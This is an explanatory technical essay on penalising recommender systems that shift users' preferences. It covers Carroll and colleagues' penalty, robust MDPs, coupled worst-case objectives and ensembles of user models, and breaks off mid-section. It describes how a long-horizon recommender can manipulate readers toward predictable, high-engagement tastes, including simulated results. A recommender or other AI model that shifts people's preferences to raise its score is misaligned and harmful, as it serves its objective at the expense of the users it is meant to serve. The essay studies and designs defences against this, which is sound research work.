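# Worst-case manipulation penalties over sets of plausible preference-dynamics models

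## Preference-shift penalties and the human models behind them

A recommender system chooses what a person sees next, such as headlines in a news app or videos in a feed, and its choices change that person's preferences. Someone who reads football coverage every morning for a month may come to want more of it, and a system that learns from clicks will then supply more. To discourage such shifts, designers can subtract a preference-shift penalty from the system's objective. The penalty grows with the distance between the path a user's preferences take under the system and a reference path, such as the one they would have taken under a recommender that shows random items. To compute it, designers need a model of how preferences respond to what the system shows. If that model is wrong, the penalty is wrong too, and the system may shift its users' preferences a long way with little reduction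 in its score. One remedy is to compute the penalty under every model that seems plausible and use the largest value.

### The recommender as a decision process

The usual formalism for a system that acts again and again is the Markov decision process (MDP). Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities $P(s,a,s')$: the chance of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The word "Markov" means that the current state and action fix these chances, whatever happened earlier. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for picking actions, and its discounted return is

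$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. At $\gamma=0$ the policy is myopic and only the next reward matters, while a $\gamma$ near 1 gives the policy a long horizon.

In the news app, the state is the reader, including what she currently wants from the news. The action is a slate, the list of headlines on her screen. The reward is engagement, such as a click. The transition probabilities describe how today's slate changes what she will want tomorrow.

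The app records slates and clicks but never observes the reader's preferences, so designers have to infer them using two models. A user choice model gives the probability of each click, given the slate and the reader's present preferences. A preference-dynamics model predicts how those preferences change in response to what the app does, so it is the part of the transition probabilities that concerns the reader. According to *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), which analyzes recommenders as dynamical systems, researchers either take the preference-dynamics model from existing theory, such as work on how opinions spread, or learn it from data.

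### Why a long horizon rewards changing the reader

In a hypothetical example, a reader with varied tastes clicks on a mixed slate half the time and on a slate of partisan commentary 30 percent of the time. One day of partisan commentary turns her into a partisan reader, who clicks on partisan slates 90 percent of the time. A myopic app shows her the mixed slate, because 0.5 is greater than 0.3. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$, showing mixed slates forever returns $0.5/(1-0.9)=5$, while showing partisan slates returns $0.3+0.9\times0.9/(1-0.9)=8.4$. Converting her gives the higher return at any discount factor above one third.

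Her tastes don't appear in the reward. The gain from changing them comes entirely through the transition probabilities, and an objective that counts clicks scores the change as a success. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) trace the worry to Stuart Russell, who argued that a recommender built on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error for long-run reward) might learn to act on more than the user's current interests. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which Russell co-wrote, proposed the best-developed penalty. Carroll and colleagues give two reasons why some preferences are easier to satisfy than others: a platform may hold more content for certain tastes, and strong tastes may produce more engagement than mild ones. A shorter horizon weakens the incentive to shift preferences, but they cite earlier work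 in which even myopic recommenders moved users in systematically undesirable ways.

### The penalty, step by step

Carroll and colleagues represent the user's preferences at time $t$ as a vector $u_t$ and an item as a vector $x_t$. Engagement is the product $\hat r_t(u_t)=u_t^{\top}x_t$, which is large when the item points the same way as the preferences. They assume that the choice model is known, and they use the conditional logit, a standard formula from economics:

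$$\mathbb{P}(x_t=x\mid s_t,u_t)\;\propto\;\mathbb{P}(s_t=x)\,e^{\beta_c\,x^{\top}u_t}.$$

Here $s_t$ now denotes the slate, and $\mathbb{P}(s_t=x)$ is the share of it that items of type $x$ occupy. The parameter $\beta_c$ measures how predictable the user's choices are. At zero, she clicks on each type in proportion to its share of the slate, and at a high value she nearly always chooses the item that suits her best. This choice model is a strong assumption, and the paper includes a test with a mis-specified one. The paper justifies the assumption on the grounds that the problem seems too hard without something like it, because the known algorithms for learning choice and dynamics together require linear dynamics and a hidden state of known size.

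Next they learn the dynamics. A neural network reads the slates and clicks so far and outputs a belief about the user's next preferences. The choice model turns that belief into a prediction of the next click. With $h_t$ standing for all slates and clicks up to time $t$, the prediction is

$$\Pr(\text{next click}=x\mid h_t,s_{t+1})=\sum_{u}\Pr(u_{t+1}=u\mid h_t)\,\Pr(x\mid s_{t+1},u).$$

Training adjusts the network until its predicted clicks match the logged ones. The network never observes preferences, and its model of how they change is implicit in how its belief shifts as the history lengthens. That belief can be wrong even when the predicted clicks are right because, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, different beliefs about preferences can imply exactly the same clicks. With real logs, it is also hard to tell whether past choices cause later ones or whether people have stable but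 differing tastes and each keeps making similar choices. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix viewing, describes this as an old problem in economics.

Designers can use the network to simulate a policy they have not deployed. They feed in a user's log, draw a slate from the new policy, draw a click from the predicted distribution, add both to the log, and repeat. Averaging many such runs gives the expected course of the user's preferences. The penalty also requires an estimate of what the user's preferences would be if another policy had served her from the start. To estimate this, Carroll and colleagues train one network to infer her initial preferences from her later behaviour, and another to predict how those preferences would change under the other policy.

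The reference course comes from what Carroll and colleagues call "safe shifts", changes they are willing to trust without claiming that all others are bad. Their crudest candidate is no change at all, with the initial preferences $u_0$ held fixed. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) uses much the same standard when it rewards a recommender for keeping present preferences close to initial ones. But people change even without a recommender, so Carroll and colleagues add "natural preference shifts", the course that preferences take under a random recommender $\pi^{\mathrm{rnd}}$. Ideally, the user would see all content and choose freely among it. Random slates stand in for this ideal because they at least remove the policy's own agency. The random recommender is one possible reference policy. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes a cap on influence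 relative to such a baseline and suggests a human tutor as the comparison for educational systems.

The distance between the two courses is

$$D(u^{\pi}_{0:T},u^{\mathrm{safe}}_{0:T})=\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}\big[(x_t^{\pi})^{\top}u_t^{\pi}-(x_t^{\pi})^{\top}u_t^{\mathrm{safe}}\big].$$

$D$ is the score of the items the user picked under policy $\pi$, judged by her preferences under $\pi$, minus the score of the same items judged by the preferences she would have had on the safe course. It is large when she enjoys items that her unshifted self would have disliked. $D$ is not a distance in the geometric sense, because it ignores changes of taste that don't affect the scores of the chosen items, and it is negative when those items suit the safe preferences better than the current ones.

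The full objective subtracts two such distances from engagement, with weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$:

$$\sum_t\mathbb{E}\big[\hat r_t(u_t^{\pi})\big]-\nu_1 D(u^{\pi}_{0:T},u_0)-\nu_2 D(u^{\pi}_{0:T},u^{\mathrm{rnd}}_{0:T}).$$

Substituting the definition of $D$ and collecting terms leaves $(1-\nu_1-\nu_2)$ times engagement under current preferences, plus $\nu_1$ times engagement under initial preferences, plus $\nu_2$ times engagement under natural ones. Dividing through by the first coefficient gives the objective that Carroll and colleagues optimise, written here with the chosen item as a common factor:

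$$\sum_t\mathbb{E}\Big[(x_t^{\pi})^{\top}\big(u_t^{\pi}+\nu_1'\,u_0+\nu_2'\,u_t^{\mathrm{rnd}}\big)\Big],\qquad \nu_i'=\frac{\nu_i}{1-\nu_1-\nu_2}.$$

The division is valid only when $\nu_1+\nu_2<1$. The paper's experiments weight all three terms equally, which corresponds to $\nu_1=\nu_2=1/3$. The derivation subtracts $D$ from the reward, which discourages shifts, but the paper's training pseudocode adds it.

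### The simulated test

Real people's preferences can't be observed directly, so Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose preferences they could read. Preferences and items are directions on a circle. Users start near 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°, and their preferences change by a rule adapted from an economic theory of chosen preferences. At each step, a user expects future slates to resemble the current one and drifts toward tastes that would make those slates more enjoyable. Carroll and colleagues made users slightly more predictable around 80° and much more predictable around 270°. A recommender gets more engagement from predictable users, so both regions act as attractors, and the stronger one lies far from where users begin. They chose this layout so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and they caution that not every real setting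 would lead a system to do so.

The logged data contained 10,000 trajectories of 10 steps each, 7,500 of them for training. Half came from a policy that showed the random recommender's slate 80 percent of the time, so the logs covered the reference policy well by design. The recommenders chose among six slate types, and the long-horizon ones used $\gamma=0.99$. In the first comparison, the recommenders trained directly on the artificial users, and the experimenters scored them with the true dynamics. Each entry below is the total for a run, averaged over 1,000 runs.

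| Score under true dynamics | Myopic, no penalty | Long-horizon, no penalty | Myopic, penalty | Long-horizon, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement, current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Same items, initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Same items, natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-horizon recommender earned the most engagement and drove users into one region of the circle. The items they ended up choosing had no value to them by their initial tastes, and negative value by the tastes they would have developed under random slates. With the penalty, the sum rose from 6.33 to 16.05. Some of that rise is built in, because the penalised recommenders were optimising the sum. Engagement fell by about 30 percent, to a little below the myopic level, which Carroll and colleagues call a slight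 loss. Their better evidence is their plots of users' preferences, which visibly stayed closer to the natural course under the penalised recommender.

### Where the learned model went wrong

In practice, designers would not know the true dynamics or have permission to train a manipulative policy on live users. Carroll and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment inside the learned model. They trained the long-horizon recommenders on simulated clicks and scored them twice, once with the model's estimates and once with the ground truth.

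| Trained in simulation | No penalty, estimated | No penalty, true | Penalty, estimated | Penalty, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement, current preferences | 6.49 | 6.40 | 5.78 | 5.48 |
| Same items, initial preferences | −0.80 | −1.24 | 4.94 | 5.61 |
| Same items, natural preferences | 1.48 | −1.83 | 4.41 | 4.43 |
| Sum | 7.17 | 3.36 | 15.15 | 15.52 |

The learned model estimated the unpenalised policy's summed score at 7.17, when the true dynamics gave 3.36. Its estimate for the penalised policy was nearly right, at 15.15 against 15.52. Most of the first error comes from one row of the table. The model predicted engagement to within a tenth of a point, but it valued the chosen items at 1.48 under natural preferences, where the true figure was −1.83. In the model, users shown random slates would have drifted some way toward the items the policy was pushing, while the true users would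 have drifted away from them. The model therefore understated the policy's distance from the natural course by about two fifths, at 5.01 instead of 8.23 (both figures follow from the table by subtraction). This row depends on the counterfactual network, which Carroll and colleagues report predicted somewhat less well than the others. They suggest this is because its starting beliefs were approximate and it had to generalise to a policy absent from training.

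The understatement is the reason to worry about relying on a single model. It made the policy that affected its users most look less harmful than it was, so a designer who trusted the estimate would have subtracted too small a penalty.

The penalised policy still beat the unpenalised one under both the learned model and the true dynamics. This also held for the recommenders trained on true users, where the estimates were 14.87 against 8.91 and the true sums 16.05 against 6.33. Carroll and colleagues take this as initial evidence that the method can work without observing preferences, which seems fair, though the margins were wide enough that even a large error would not have changed the ranking. The order flipped where two policies were close. The penalised recommender trained on true users beat the one trained in simulation by 16.05 to 15.52 under the true dynamics, but lost by 14.87 to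 15.15 under the learned model. An optimiser also has few ways to exploit a model's mistakes when there are only six slate types and a one-dimensional circle of tastes, and would have many more in a commercial recommender with millions of items.

All of these users were artificial. Searches of work from 2023 to October 2026 found no test of the method on real people. Of the nearest studies, *SimUSER* (2025) also used simulated users. It had 50 language-model users scroll through a recommender that offered only action and horror films, and after more than 20 pages they tended to rate those genres higher. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) used real Amazon book data to test whether the recommender had made it harder for people to change their preferences over time. It used a different measure, Barrier-to-Exit, and did not train a penalised system.

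### From one model to a set of models

An ambiguity set is the collection of models that a designer considers plausible. In the invented example, the news reader was certain to become partisan after one day. A designer with a few months of logs might know only that the chance that a reader becomes partisan is between 10 and 60 percent, and the set would then contain every preference-dynamics model with a chance in that range. Designers often start instead from their best estimate, called the nominal model, and include every model within a chosen statistical distance of it, called the radius of the set. At radius zero the set contains only the nominal model, as in Carroll and colleagues' experiment.

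Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is the general method of choosing the decision with the best expected result under the least favourable distribution in such a set. *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (Xue and Sun, 2024) gives a small example in which the set is a ball of radius $\rho$ around a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, and the loss is a parameter $\theta$ times the outcome. The worst-case loss equals the ordinary expected loss plus $\sqrt{2\rho\sigma^2}\,|\theta|$. Guarding against the worst distribution here adds a penalty on large values of $\theta$ that grows with the square root of the radius.

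A robust MDP applies the same idea to decisions over time. Its transition probabilities are known only to lie in an ambiguity set $\mathcal{U}$, and the aim is to maximize the worst-case return, $\sup_{\pi}\inf_{P\in\mathcal{U}}R(\pi,P)$. Grand-Clément dates the field's growth to the mid-2000s. *Session-Level Dynamic Ad Load Optimization using Offline Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a robust MDP to place advertisements, with an ambiguity set that allows for changes in users' behaviour over time. The feedback in that system is advertising revenue and engagement, though, so optimizing for the worst case protects the platform's return.

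Repeated searches found no published method that takes the worst case of a manipulation penalty over a set of preference-dynamics models. The version described here combines a penalty from research on recommenders with the worst-case approach of DRO and robust MDPs. Kanwal and Tran's work on the penalty comes close. They limit how far a policy may move preferences from a baseline, both in total and at each step, but their limit uses a single model of the dynamics. They also insist that designers learn how preferences evolve rather than assume it.

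Closely related work by Xue and Sun comes from performative prediction, the study of predictors that change the population they predict, as when a lender's scoring rule alters how applicants behave. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of that field, presents their method as one way to handle a mis-specified model of how people react. Xue and Sun take a set of possible reactions around the best guess and minimise the worst expected loss over that set. Their loss is a prediction loss and involves no reference policy. They prove that if the set contains the true reaction, the true loss cannot exceed the worst-case loss. The proof needs only the fact that the maximum over a set is at least as large as the value at any member, so the same bound holds for a preference-shift penalty if the set contains the true dynamics.

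## Writing the worst-case penalty

Let $E(\pi)$ be the engagement that a policy $\pi$ earns, and let $D_m(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ be the distance it moves users' preferences from the reference course if the preference-dynamics model $m$ is true. Designers choose an ambiguity set $\mathcal U$ of such models and solve

$$\max_{\pi}\Big[E(\pi)-\lambda\max_{m\in\mathcal U}D_m(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big].$$

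The weight $\lambda$ is the amount of engagement that offsets one unit of shift. If $\mathcal U$ contains a single model and the reference policy is the random recommender, the objective is the same as Carroll and colleagues' without its initial-preferences term. Adding models to $\mathcal U$ can raise the penalty but never lower it.

### Three feeds and two models

Suppose a news app can serve an unranked feed W, a balanced feed B, or a sensational feed S, with W as the reference policy. The designers have two preference-dynamics models, $m_1$ and $m_2$, and no good reason to rule out either. They measure shift as the increase, relative to W, in the probability that a reader comes to prefer sensational news. With $\lambda=5$, a feed that raises this probability by 0.2 incurs a penalty of one point of engagement. All the numbers are invented.

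| | W | B | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Chance of coming to prefer sensational news, $m_1$ | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Chance of coming to prefer sensational news, $m_2$ | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Score with $m_2$ alone | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.75 |
| Worst-case score, coupled | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Worst-case score, uncoupled | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.25 |

Designers who trusted $m_2$ alone would deploy S, because its shift of 0.05 brings a penalty of only 0.25 points. Under $m_1$, the shift is 0.30 and the penalty is 1.5. With both models in the set, S therefore scores 0.5, less than the unranked feed, and B has the highest score at 1.5. B scores 0.15 points lower than S if $m_2$ is true and 1 point higher if $m_1$ is true.

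The coupled score compares each feed with W under one model at a time and then takes the larger difference. The uncoupled score takes the feed's highest chance under any model and subtracts W's lowest chance under any model, even when the two come from different models. For S, that is 0.40 from $m_1$ minus 0.05 from $m_2$. The uncoupled score penalizes even W for a shift of 0.05 from itself, only because the models disagree about W.

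The uncoupled version subtracts W's lowest chance, which is the same number whichever feed the designers are scoring. The subtraction therefore can't affect the ranking, and the reference policy drops out of the comparison, so the uncoupled version does more than add caution to the penalty. The order of the feeds stays the same in the table, but it could change if the set also contained a model in which an election campaign turns most readers toward sensational news whatever they see. That model would give the highest chance for all three feeds, so their penalties would be nearly equal and S would win on engagement. The coupled comparison cancels the effect of the campaign, and B still wins.

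### Robust baseline regret

The coupled comparison has a precedent in work on replacing a policy that a business already uses. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, considered a company that has logs from its current policy, the baseline, and wants a better one without trying it out on customers first. The company builds a simulator from the logs and has a bound on the simulator's error for each state and action. The ambiguity set $\Xi$ contains every transition model $\xi$ within those bounds. With $\rho(\pi,\xi)$ for the return of policy $\pi$ under $\xi$, and $\pi_B$ for the baseline, they solve

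$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\xi\in\Xi}\big(\rho(\pi,\xi)-\rho(\pi_B,\xi)\big).$$

The returns of the new policy and the baseline use the same model $\xi$. The usual test instead accepts a new policy only if $\min_{\xi}\rho(\pi,\xi)\ge\max_{\xi}\rho(\pi_B,\xi)$, so its return in its worst model must be at least the baseline's return in its best model. When the error bounds are wide, the baseline itself can fail this test.

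Petrik and colleagues illustrate the difference with a problem in which the company knows the transitions in one state exactly and those in another state poorly. The baseline makes a small mistake in the first state and acts optimally in the second. Depending on which model is true, the optimal policy returns 11 or −9, and the baseline 10 or −10. The optimal policy is better by one point either way, so the coupled objective selects it. The usual test rejects the optimal policy because it compares that policy's worst return, −9, with the baseline's best, 10.

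Their safety guarantee is that if the true transitions lie in the set, the chosen policy does at least as well under them as the baseline. The baseline's gain over itself is zero under every model, so the best policy's worst-case gain is at least zero, and its true gain is at least as large as its worst-case gain.

The same reasoning works for the preference-shift penalty, though Petrik and colleagues did not apply it there. The reference policy has zero shift under every model, so the winning policy $\hat\pi$ must score at least $E(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Rearranging gives

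$$\max_{m\in\mathcal U}D_m(\hat\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le\frac{E(\hat\pi)-E(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{\lambda}.$$

In the feed example, B earns 0.6 more than W, so its shift could be at most 0.12 under either model, and it is actually 0.02. The bound limits the true shift only if the true dynamics are in the set. The bound also requires the reference to be a policy, because if the designers measured shift from each reader's initial preferences, even the unranked feed would be penalized for changes of taste that happen anyway. The bound is relative to the reference, so a reference feed that pushed readers toward sensational news would still count as zero shift.

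*Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023) applies the coupled objective to learned models. Its set contains every model that fits the logged data almost as well as the best-fitting one, and it proves the same kind of guarantee for any reference policy, including those the logs don't cover. Its toy example has five cells in a row. The logs show only moves to the left, where the reward is 0.1, while the reference policy goes right and earns 1.0. Some models that fit the logs give the reference policy its high reward, and under those models any policy that goes left falls far behind. The learner can avoid this only by copying the reference policy. A platform that has rarely served unranked feeds is in a similar position, and a coupled penalty would pull it toward the unranked feed where it has little data.

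Petrik and colleagues proved that their problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. Even finding the worst model for a fixed policy is NP-hard, because a single set of transitions has to make the new policy perform badly and the baseline perform well at once. Their proof concerns sets that vary the transitions separately for each state and action. With a short list of models, as in the feed example, designers can simulate both policies under each model and take the largest difference.

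**Randomised policies.** An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but under robust baseline regret the optimal policy may have to be randomised. Petrik and colleagues show this with two actions and two possible models. The first action beats the baseline by 1 under one model and by 0 under the other, and the second action does the reverse. Each action alone guarantees a gain of zero, while choosing between them with a fair coin guarantees an expected gain of one half. The loss from ruling out randomisation is not bounded by any constant factor. Grand-Clément points out that a randomised policy can be hard to justify to practitioners, for instance in medicine, but recommenders already randomise slates in experiments. In the feed example, randomising brings no benefit because $m_1$ is the worst model for both B and S.

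To make the problem easier to solve, Petrik and colleagues set the simulator's error to zero wherever the new policy takes the baseline's action. The baseline's return then no longer depends on the model, and the problem becomes an ordinary robust MDP, which is solvable in polynomial time for the sets they use. They consider this assumption reasonable because companies usually collect their data by running the baseline, and because errors in the transitions often affect both policies alike. They tested the approximation on a simulated website whose customers differ in satisfaction, averaging over 40 runs. With few samples, it improved on the baseline by more than the other methods did, while the policy that was optimal in the simulator could be much worse than the baseline.

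Their first reason is weak for recommenders. The reference policy is typically a random or unranked feed, but most of a commercial platform's logs come from its engagement ranker. Carroll and colleagues' learned model made its largest error in predicting the reference course, even though their logs covered the random recommender well. Assuming no error for the reference would leave that error out of the set. Designers who want to use the approximation would do better to serve the reference feed to a small group of users first.

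Another way around the hardness, due to Laroche and colleagues, is to require the new policy to copy the baseline wherever the logs contain too few examples of a state and action. In *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020) extend this method to a baseline known only from logs. For example, a platform might want to use the front page that its human editors once laid out as the reference. Simão and colleagues show that a baseline estimated from such logs still supports a safety guarantee, with an extra error that shrinks with the square root of the number of logged trajectories.

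### Whether engagement should face the worst case too

The objective above takes engagement as given. Designers could instead score engagement and shift under the same model and take the worst total:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{m\in\mathcal U}\big[E_m(\pi)-\lambda D_m(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big].$$

This version describes one possible world at a time, is closer to a standard robust MDP, and accounts for how long-run engagement depends on preference changes. The main argument against it is that engagement and manipulation tend to rise together, so a model in which a feed converts many readers is often one in which it also gets a lot of engagement from them. Suppose S's engagement were 3.8 under $m_1$, because converted readers click more, and 2.0 under $m_2$. Its total would be 2.3 under $m_1$ and 1.75 under $m_2$, because the extra engagement under $m_1$ would more than offset the larger manipulation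 penalty. The worst case would now be $m_2$, the model with the smaller shift, and S would beat B by 1.75 to 1.5.

If the worst case applies only to the penalty and engagement comes from $m_2$, S scores 0.5 and B wins. But if the designers' nominal model were $m_1$, S would score 2.3 and win. They could remove this dependence on the nominal model by taking a separate worst case for each term, using the lowest engagement and the largest shift under any model. That is the most cautious option, but for S it combines the low engagement of $m_2$ with the large shift of $m_1$, which cannot both be true.

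The evidence on model error favours leaving engagement out of the worst case, at least where the platform can measure engagement. Carroll and colleagues' learned model predicted engagement accurately and was badly wrong only about the preference shift. Taking the worst case over engagement mainly protects the platform's revenue, and it can largely determine which policy is chosen when the models disagree about clicks.

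### A penalty or a limit

Instead of penalizing shift, designers can forbid shifts above a limit. In the feed example, a limit of 0.03 allows B, with a shift of 0.02, and excludes S. The penalty would allow S if its engagement rose above 3.0, but the limit excludes it however many clicks it gets. With a limit, designers also don't have to decide how much engagement a changed preference is worth. However, if the set of models is wide, there may be no policy that satisfies the limit. The coupled comparison prevents this because the reference policy's shift is zero under every model. Without coupling, the shifts of W, B and S are 0.05, 0.07 and 0.35, so a limit of 0.03 would exclude all three.

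In a robust constrained MDP, the agent maximises its worst-case return over a set of MDPs, subject to a limit that must also hold in the worst case. *Robust Constrained-MDPs* (2020) is an early formulation with a fixed cost budget. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) requires the constraint to hold for every MDP in the set and uses a primal-dual method, which adjusts the weight on a penalty during training. Primal-dual methods work in ordinary constrained MDPs because strong duality holds under mild conditions, meaning that the best value under the limit equals the best value of the penalised objective at the right weight.

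Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, showed that strong duality can fail when the main reward and the constraint are each evaluated in their own worst case. Their counterexample has two states, which can be called home and away. At home, the agent can stay or try to leave, and an attempt to leave succeeds with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. From away, it always returns. The agent earns the main reward at home and the reward that the constraint protects when away, and the policy only chooses how often to try to leave. The worst case for the main reward is a 0.75 probability of leaving successfully, while the worst case for the constraint is 0.25.

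If the probability were known, the main reward would fall in a straight line as the constraint became stricter, and a penalty could match the limit. With the two worst cases the line becomes a curve that sags below the straight line between its ends. Whatever its weight, the penalised objective is then highest at one end, where the agent either always tries to leave or never does. With a discount factor of 0.5 and a required constraint value of 1/9, Ma and colleagues' formulas imply that the best policy tries to leave about 47 percent of the time and earns 1.70. Always trying earns 1.45, and never trying breaks the constraint. The best penalised value is 1.73, a small gap, but no weight makes the penalised objective select the policy that the limit selects. (The paper gives the gap as 21/22, at a required value of 1. No policy can meet that requirement, because with those numbers the worst-case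 constraint value never exceeds 2/9.)

Designers who want a limit on preference shift should therefore impose it directly and not expect to reach it by tuning $\lambda$. Gradient training on a penalised objective can also stall when the two terms come from different models. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) gives a two-model example where the gradients of the objective and the constraint cancel at a suboptimal policy, so training stops there. The penalty-only objective can also combine engagement from one model with shift from another, so it may have the same problem. Kitamura and colleagues proposed an algorithm that avoids the cancellation, but they have since added an erratum that withdraws its guarantee and cites a proof that finding a near-optimal policy is NP-hard even for rectangular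 sets.

In a small test by Ma and colleagues, an agent had to cross a grid to a target while keeping a cost for hitting hazards below 0.2. It trained on a grid where every move went as intended and was tested on a slippery one. The method without a worst case learned the shortest path, which ran close to the hazards. The robust method learned a longer path that stayed safe when the agent slipped. Neither this work nor the rest of the literature on robust constrained MDPs directly covers a coupled limit, because the standard formulation compares the constraint with a fixed number, whereas a coupled limit compares two policies under each model.

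### A set of models or a set of reader mixes

So far $m_1$ and $m_2$ have been rival theories about every reader. They could also describe two kinds of reader, susceptible and resistant, who use the app in unknown proportions. The distribution over types is then uncertain, which is the natural setting for DRO. *Distributionally Robust Graph Out-of-Distribution Recommendation via Diffusion Model* (2025) uses DRO to train a recommender meant to stay accurate when its data shift. *Distributionally robust optimization for recommendation selection* (2026) chooses a list of items by their expected total rating under the worst distribution of ratings consistent with an estimated mean and covariance. Neither considers how recommendations affect preferences.

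If a share $q$ of readers is susceptible, S scores $1.75-1.25q$ and B scores $1.6-0.1q$, so S scores higher when fewer than about 13 percent are susceptible. Suppose the designers' best estimate is 5 percent, where S scores 1.69 and B scores 1.60. A ball around that estimate with a radius of 0.1 in Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another) contains shares of up to about 17 percent, where B scores higher. If the ball covers every possible share, the worst case is that all readers are susceptible, and the result is the same as for the set of two models.

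Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, tested a policy over a set of this kind. They defined three groups of annotators, who favour detailed, concise and hedged text respectively. Their set contains every mix of the groups within a Kullback-Leibler radius of the nominal mix, which has equal shares. They trained a robust policy to choose film-review continuations and sampled 600 mixes at each test radius. They then measured the share of mixes under which the robust policy's choice had at least a 50 percent chance of beating a standard policy's. Averaged over the prompts, that share was at least 76.6 percent for all 25 pairings of training and test radius in their results table.

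A set of mixes makes sense when designers understand each type of reader fairly well but are unsure how many of each they serve. But the resulting penalty measures only the average effect across readers. With 5 percent susceptible readers, S raises the average chance of coming to prefer sensational news by about 0.06, but raises it by 0.30 for the susceptible readers. Designers who want to protect each reader should take the worst case over types, regardless of their shares.

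### Ambiguity about the preferences themselves

Most recent work that joins ambiguity sets to human preferences is about what people prefer, and it does not model how a system changes them. The work comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's comparisons of responses. The robust Nash formulation of Ahmed and colleagues starts from a table of probabilities that a person prefers one response to another. Their ambiguity set contains every table within a given divergence of the estimated one, and the training objective is

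$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\nu}\min_{p\in\mathcal P}J(\pi,\nu;p).$$

Here $J$ is the chance that a response from policy $\pi$ beats one from a rival policy $\nu$ if the table $p$ is right, with extra terms that keep both policies close to a reference model. The solution is the policy with the highest win rate against its strongest rival under the least favourable table.

Ahmed and colleagues built 60 small games in which each of three responses beats one of the others, and one of the three preferences has a margin of only 1.5 to 4 percentage points. At the radius used in training, the robust policy had a better worst-case value than the standard one in all 60 games, by 0.016 to 0.049 on average depending on the radius. However, the policy trained at the largest radius did worse on average than the standard policy when the preference tables changed only slightly. On a summarisation task, outside language-model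 judges preferred the robust policy in five of six configurations. Ahmed and colleagues say that none of the experiments verifies their guarantees.

Other papers place the ambiguity elsewhere in the same pipeline. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) puts it on the rankings people give to lists of responses. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) treats the learned reward as uncertain and covers several rules, including taking the lowest score from a group of reward models. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also makes a coupled comparison, but with the best policy in each plausible world instead of a fixed reference. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the ambiguity-set template carries over directly from transition laws to annotators'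 preferences.

A system trained in any of these ways has to satisfy people whose preferences it knows imperfectly, and its objective contains no term for changing those preferences. For the news reader, such a system would account for uncertainty about what she likes now, whereas a worst-case preference-shift penalty accounts for uncertainty about how a month of the feed will change what she likes. The difference matters most after deployment. Ahmed and colleagues name later shifts in preferences as one reason to use an ambiguity set, and under their objective a policy that still wins after the shift is a success, even if the policy itself caused the shift. Designers could use both kinds of ambiguity at once. Carroll and colleagues' penalty assumes a known user choice model, and a set could vary that model along with the dynamics.

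## Building the set of models from data

The worst-case penalty protects readers only if the set includes the true preference dynamics, or at least a model in which the chosen policy shifts preferences as much as it really would. Designers can try to build such a set from a platform's logs in two ways. They can train several user models and use them as the set, or they can estimate one table of transition probabilities and include every table within a statistical margin of it. Researchers developed both methods for other problems. Because both rely on logs of choices, the set may not cover large errors in the models.

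### Training an ensemble of user models

An ensemble is a group of models trained on the same task, and its members can serve as a finite ambiguity set. Here each member is a user simulator. *Value Function Decomposition in Markov Recommendation Process* (2025) builds one in a typical way. It cuts each logged history into slates, pairs each slate with the history before it, and trains a sequence model to predict the user's responses. The simulator then starts from a real user's history, responds to each new slate, and ends the session when the simulated user's patience runs out. For a preference-shift penalty, the simulator must also estimate preferences, as Carroll and colleagues' network does through its choice model.

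The procedure for an ensemble has five steps:

1. Draw users from the logs at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original. Keep each user's whole history together, because one person's clicks depend on each other.
2. Train a model on the sample. Repeat both steps for each member, changing the random seed, the network architecture and, where possible, the choice model.
3. Drop any member that predicts held-out clicks clearly worse than the others.
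4. Simulate the candidate policy and the reference policy in every member, from the same starting users, and compute the shift.
5. Use the largest shift as the penalty.

An ensemble of ten models will almost never contain the true model, but the penalty fails to cover the true shift only if every model in the ensemble underestimates it.

### What disagreement between members measures

Models in the set can differ for several reasons. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) distinguishes five sources of error in a learned model. The table lists them as they apply to a user model.

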